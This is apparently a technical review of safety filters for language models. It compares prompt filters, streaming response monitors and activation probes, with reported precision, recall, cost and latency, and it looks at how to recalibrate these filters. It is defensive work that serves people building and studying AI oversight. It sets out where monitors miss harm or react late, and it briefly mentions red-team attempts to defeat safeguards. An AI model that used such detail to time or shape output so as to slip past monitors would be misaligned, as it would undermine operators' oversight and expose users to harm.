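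A tester who has only the overall percentage can't resample. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) handles this by calculating the interval with the number of prompts (52) as the sample size instead of the number of responses (670), which makes the interval about 3.6 times as wide (author's calculation). This is cautious because it treats all the responses to a prompt as a single observation.

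How precisely a test measures recall depends on the number of harmful responses in the test set, not on its total size. By Anglin's figures, measuring a recall of 95% with a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points takes 93 harmful examples. In the running example, collecting that many takes about 5,500 randomly chosen prompts with one response each (author's calculation).

### How much the response adds

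When chance determines whether a prompt yields a harmful response, a prompt filter can't predict the outcome. To measure how much the response adds, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with full responses, then tested each one with and without the response. The test set had 6,998 prompt-response pairs from their corpus of answers from seven models, and 3.56% of the pairs were harmful.

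| Classifier | Area, prompt only | Area, with response | Precision, prompt only | Precision, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 47% | 64% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 46% | 61% |
| WildGuard | 0.38 | 0.69 | 49% | 58% |
| LAYA | 0.51 | 0.71 | 48% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.05 | 0.885 | 7% | 75% |

"Area" is the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.036 for random scores. Four of the five classifiers therefore did much better than chance from the prompt alone, but about half of the interactions they blocked were safe. Llama Guard was close to random when it saw only the prompt, but it was the best of the five when it also saw the response.

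The gap may be overstated, because Mishra and colleagues trained no classifier on prompts alone. A classifier that always sees the response during training can learn to ignore clues in the prompt. This is the most likely explanation for Llama Guard's collapse, since its makers designed it to read both the prompt and the response. The other four scores are a better guide to the gap, but they too could rise with prompt-only training.

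There is also a limit to how far they could rise. Suppose a filter blocked exactly the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, and blocked them for every model. It would stop all the harm, but only 43% of the responses it blocked would be harmful (author's calculation). A precision of just under 50% from the prompt alone is therefore better than it looks. A filter for a single model could do better, because part of this limit comes from differences between the seven models.

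Most of the benefit of showing a classifier the response comes from the beginning of the response. With only the first 30% of each response, the five classifiers that Mishra and colleagues tested reached about 85–95% of their full-response scores. Four of the five got most of the gain from the first 10%. Llama Guard's area under the curve rose from 0.05 to about 0.78 at 30%.

These results come from single checks at fixed points. A working monitor checks repeatedly and stops at the first alarm, so it has many chances to stop a harmless response. Mishra and colleagues did not run such a monitor from start to finish.

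### Monitors that read the response as it appears

Checking a response repeatedly as it is generated can raise the false positive rate. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete responses. It wrongly flagged 37% of harmless responses when it ran after every token, compared with 7% when it ran only on the finished text.

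To solve this, they trained a monitor to label individual tokens. It stops the response once it flags a set number of tokens, between 1 and 10. Raising that number increased precision from about 84% to 98% and reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. The largest version caught 97% of harmful responses and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. For harmful responses, it made its decision after 18% of the tokens on average, and it caught over 80% of these responses within the first 30% of their tokens.

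About 44% of the responses in this dataset are harmful, so the precision is higher than it would be in ordinary traffic. At the same error rates, the monitor in the running example would stop 164 of the 169 harmful responses and about 224 harmless ones, a precision of 42% instead of 97% (author's calculation). That is still much better than the ideal prompt filter, which blocks 840 harmless responses to stop 160 harmful ones.

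The advantage comes from seeing part of the sampled response. Before the first token, the chance of a harmful response is p. In the earlier example, where the model refuses after "Sorry" and responds harmfully after "Sure", the first word moves that chance from 0.05 to either 0 or 1. In real responses, it usually changes more gradually.

In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a monitor called StreamGuard to estimate this changing risk. For each partial response, they have four language models write four continuations each, score all 16 with a judge, and use the average as a soft label. A text can therefore get a high score before it contains anything harmful. Of 813 unsafe responses, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% before the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. A comparable monitor that looks for the point where the text becomes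 unsafe flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%.

They also tried other ways to turn the 16 scores into a label. This nearly tests the labels discussed earlier directly. The average is a soft label, the median resembles a majority verdict, and the maximum resembles "harmful at least once in k".

| Label | Alarms on time | Missed | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
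| Median | 90.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Maximum | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

The average did better than the median on all three measures, although the differences are small and come from three training runs. The maximum caught more harm but flagged more safe responses, and a lower cutoff on the average might have had a similar effect. Because the continuations came from a fixed group of models, the scores estimate the risk for that group. A builder who wants to estimate the risk for one deployed model should sample continuations from it.

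### Filters that read the model's internal state

A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has already done most of the work, but it requires access to the model's internals.

In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the activations just after the first token to predict whether the finished response will be harmful. They selected the most informative activations in each layer, grouped similar ones and trained a small classifier on the group averages. Across two models and five sets of risky prompts, this classifier had the highest F1 in nine of ten comparisons, even though some competing classifiers used the prompt and ten tokens of the response.

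I would treat the exact scores with caution. The study used only one response per prompt and kept only responses on which three judges agreed, which removed many of the hardest cases. For one model, two of the five prompt sets contained just nine responses that all the judges labeled harmful, and these were split across the training, validation and test sets.

Wang and colleagues also tried drawing a new first token whenever the probe predicted harm, in an experiment they describe as preliminary. Of 25 originally harmful responses, 17 became safe. Some would have become safe anyway, because a second draw for the same prompt can differ by chance. A fair test would compare this method with simply drawing again.

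Probes can also read the prompt before the model writes anything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) uses them to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probes performed about as well as classifiers built by prompting a large language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of prompts with the least certain scores to a language model reduced errors further, although the error bars were wide. Google has used this work to deploy probes in Gemini.

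Another method, *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025), uses token probabilities to compare how likely the model is to begin with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and how likely it is to begin by agreeing. The more likely refusal is relative to agreement, the higher the prompt's harm score. This works well for detecting intent, but a prompt that the model always refuses gets a high score even though its p is near zero. If the opening words largely decide the outcome, the probability of agreement could help estimate p.

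The next table compares the reported costs. The studies used different hardware and models, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Filter | Information it uses | Reported cost or delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt | Activations before the response | Under 1/10,000 of the cost of a language-model classifier | Kramár and colleagues |
| Opening probabilities | Tendency to refuse or agree | 3 to 15 milliseconds | Yang and colleagues |
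| Probe after the first token | Activations after the first step of the draw | About 0.01 milliseconds, excluding the model's own work | Wang and colleagues |
| Streaming text monitor | Prompt and response so far | 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision | Kavumba and colleagues |

A filter that checks the complete response has the most information, but the user must either wait for the check or see the text before it is checked. A streaming monitor shortens the wait, but some harmful text may already be on the screen when it stops the response. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the first tokens until the first check.

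The operator must also decide whether generation waits for each check. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that supports both options. An inline probe can stop the response before the next token but may slow it down, while an asynchronous probe adds no delay but may react too late. For inline probes, the operator also chooses whether the response continues or stops when a check times out. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that checking every token is practical only if the probe is built into the software that runs the model. *AERIC* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether harmful text is about to begin, so that the system can act before the user sees it.

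### Why keep a prompt filter

A prompt filter acts before the model writes anything, so when it blocks a prompt, the model produces no harmful text and uses no computing time on a response. It can also record harmful requests that the model refuses, which helps an operator find abusive users.

A prompt filter can also cover for a response monitor's misses, but its cutoff should be higher than it would be without the monitor. Suppose the monitor stops a share c of harmful responses and wrongly stops a share g of harmless ones, and one harmful response counts as much as 49 wrongful blocks. Blocking at the prompt is then worthwhile only if

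p / (1 − p) > (1 − g) / (49·(1 − c))

The table applies this rule with g = 2.3%, the false-alarm rate of Li and colleagues' monitor (author's calculations).

| One harmful response counts as | No monitor | Monitor stops 80% of harm | Monitor stops 97% of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 wrongful blocks | 2% | 9% | 42% |
| 1,999 wrongful blocks | 0.05% | 0.24% | 1.7% |

With the best monitor and the 49-to-1 ratio, the prompt filter should block only the high-risk group. The monitor and filter together would stop about 168 of the 169 harmful responses and block about 300 harmless ones, whereas the prompt filter alone would block 840 harmless ones (author's calculation). For the most severe harm, the prompt filter should still block the middle-risk prompts, which supports Mishra and colleagues' suggestion to keep prompt filters for the most severe categories. The calculation assumes that the monitor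 acts before the user can use the harmful text and that its error rates are the same for all prompts. If the monitor tends to miss the same responses as the prompt filter, the combination will be less effective.

Cunningham and colleagues built a single "exchange classifier" that first judges the prompt alone, then keeps judging the response in the context of the prompt. When testers tried to defeat the safeguards, it had 2 serious failures in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for a system with separate prompt and response classifiers. That is about half the rate, but if both systems were equally good, a split at least this favourable would still happen about a quarter of the time (author's calculation). The exchange classifier also used about 50% more compute. Their final system screens traffic with a probe first and uses less than one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute.

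### When to measure again

A harm probability applies only to one model, system prompt and sampling setting, so changing any of them can make the filter's scores wrong. Probes are especially sensitive because they depend on a particular model's activations. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with opening phrases, which transferred well between models of the same family but poorly between reasoning models and ordinary chat models.

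Testers should use the same temperature as the deployed system, even if a lower one would give steadier results. Miller shows that lowering the temperature can change both the average score and the differences between questions. If temperature 0 always gave the more likely outcome in the running example, the middle-risk prompts would never cause harm and the high-risk ones always would. A filter that blocked only the high-risk group would then look perfect (author's calculation).

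A new population of users sends a different mix of prompts, which changes the average p even though each prompt's harm probability stays the same. If middle-risk and high-risk prompts became ten times rarer in the running example, the filter that blocks both groups would stop 62% of the harm instead of 95%, because a larger share of the harm would come from low-risk prompts (author's calculation). New users may also write prompts unlike those in the training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. When Wang and colleagues trained their probe on one set of prompts and tested it on the other four, its average F1 on Llama 3.1 8B was between 42 and 59, compared with 64 to 79 when the training and test prompts came from the same set.

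A fixed panel of prompts makes changes in the model easy to detect. If the panel includes 500 middle-risk prompts, sampling one response to each would produce between 15 and 35 harmful responses in about 95% of tests. If an update doubled their harm probability, the range would be 37 to 63. At Broadwater's price, those 500 responses cost about four cents (author's calculations). The panel also needs low-risk prompts, since an update could make some of them dangerous. Detecting changes in what users ask requires a separate, fresh sample of real traffic.

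After a change, the builder should check the judge's error rates before using its labels to correct the filter. If p has changed but the prompts still rank in roughly the same order, recalibrating the scores is enough. If the order has changed, as it may with a new model, the builder has to collect new responses and retrain the filter.
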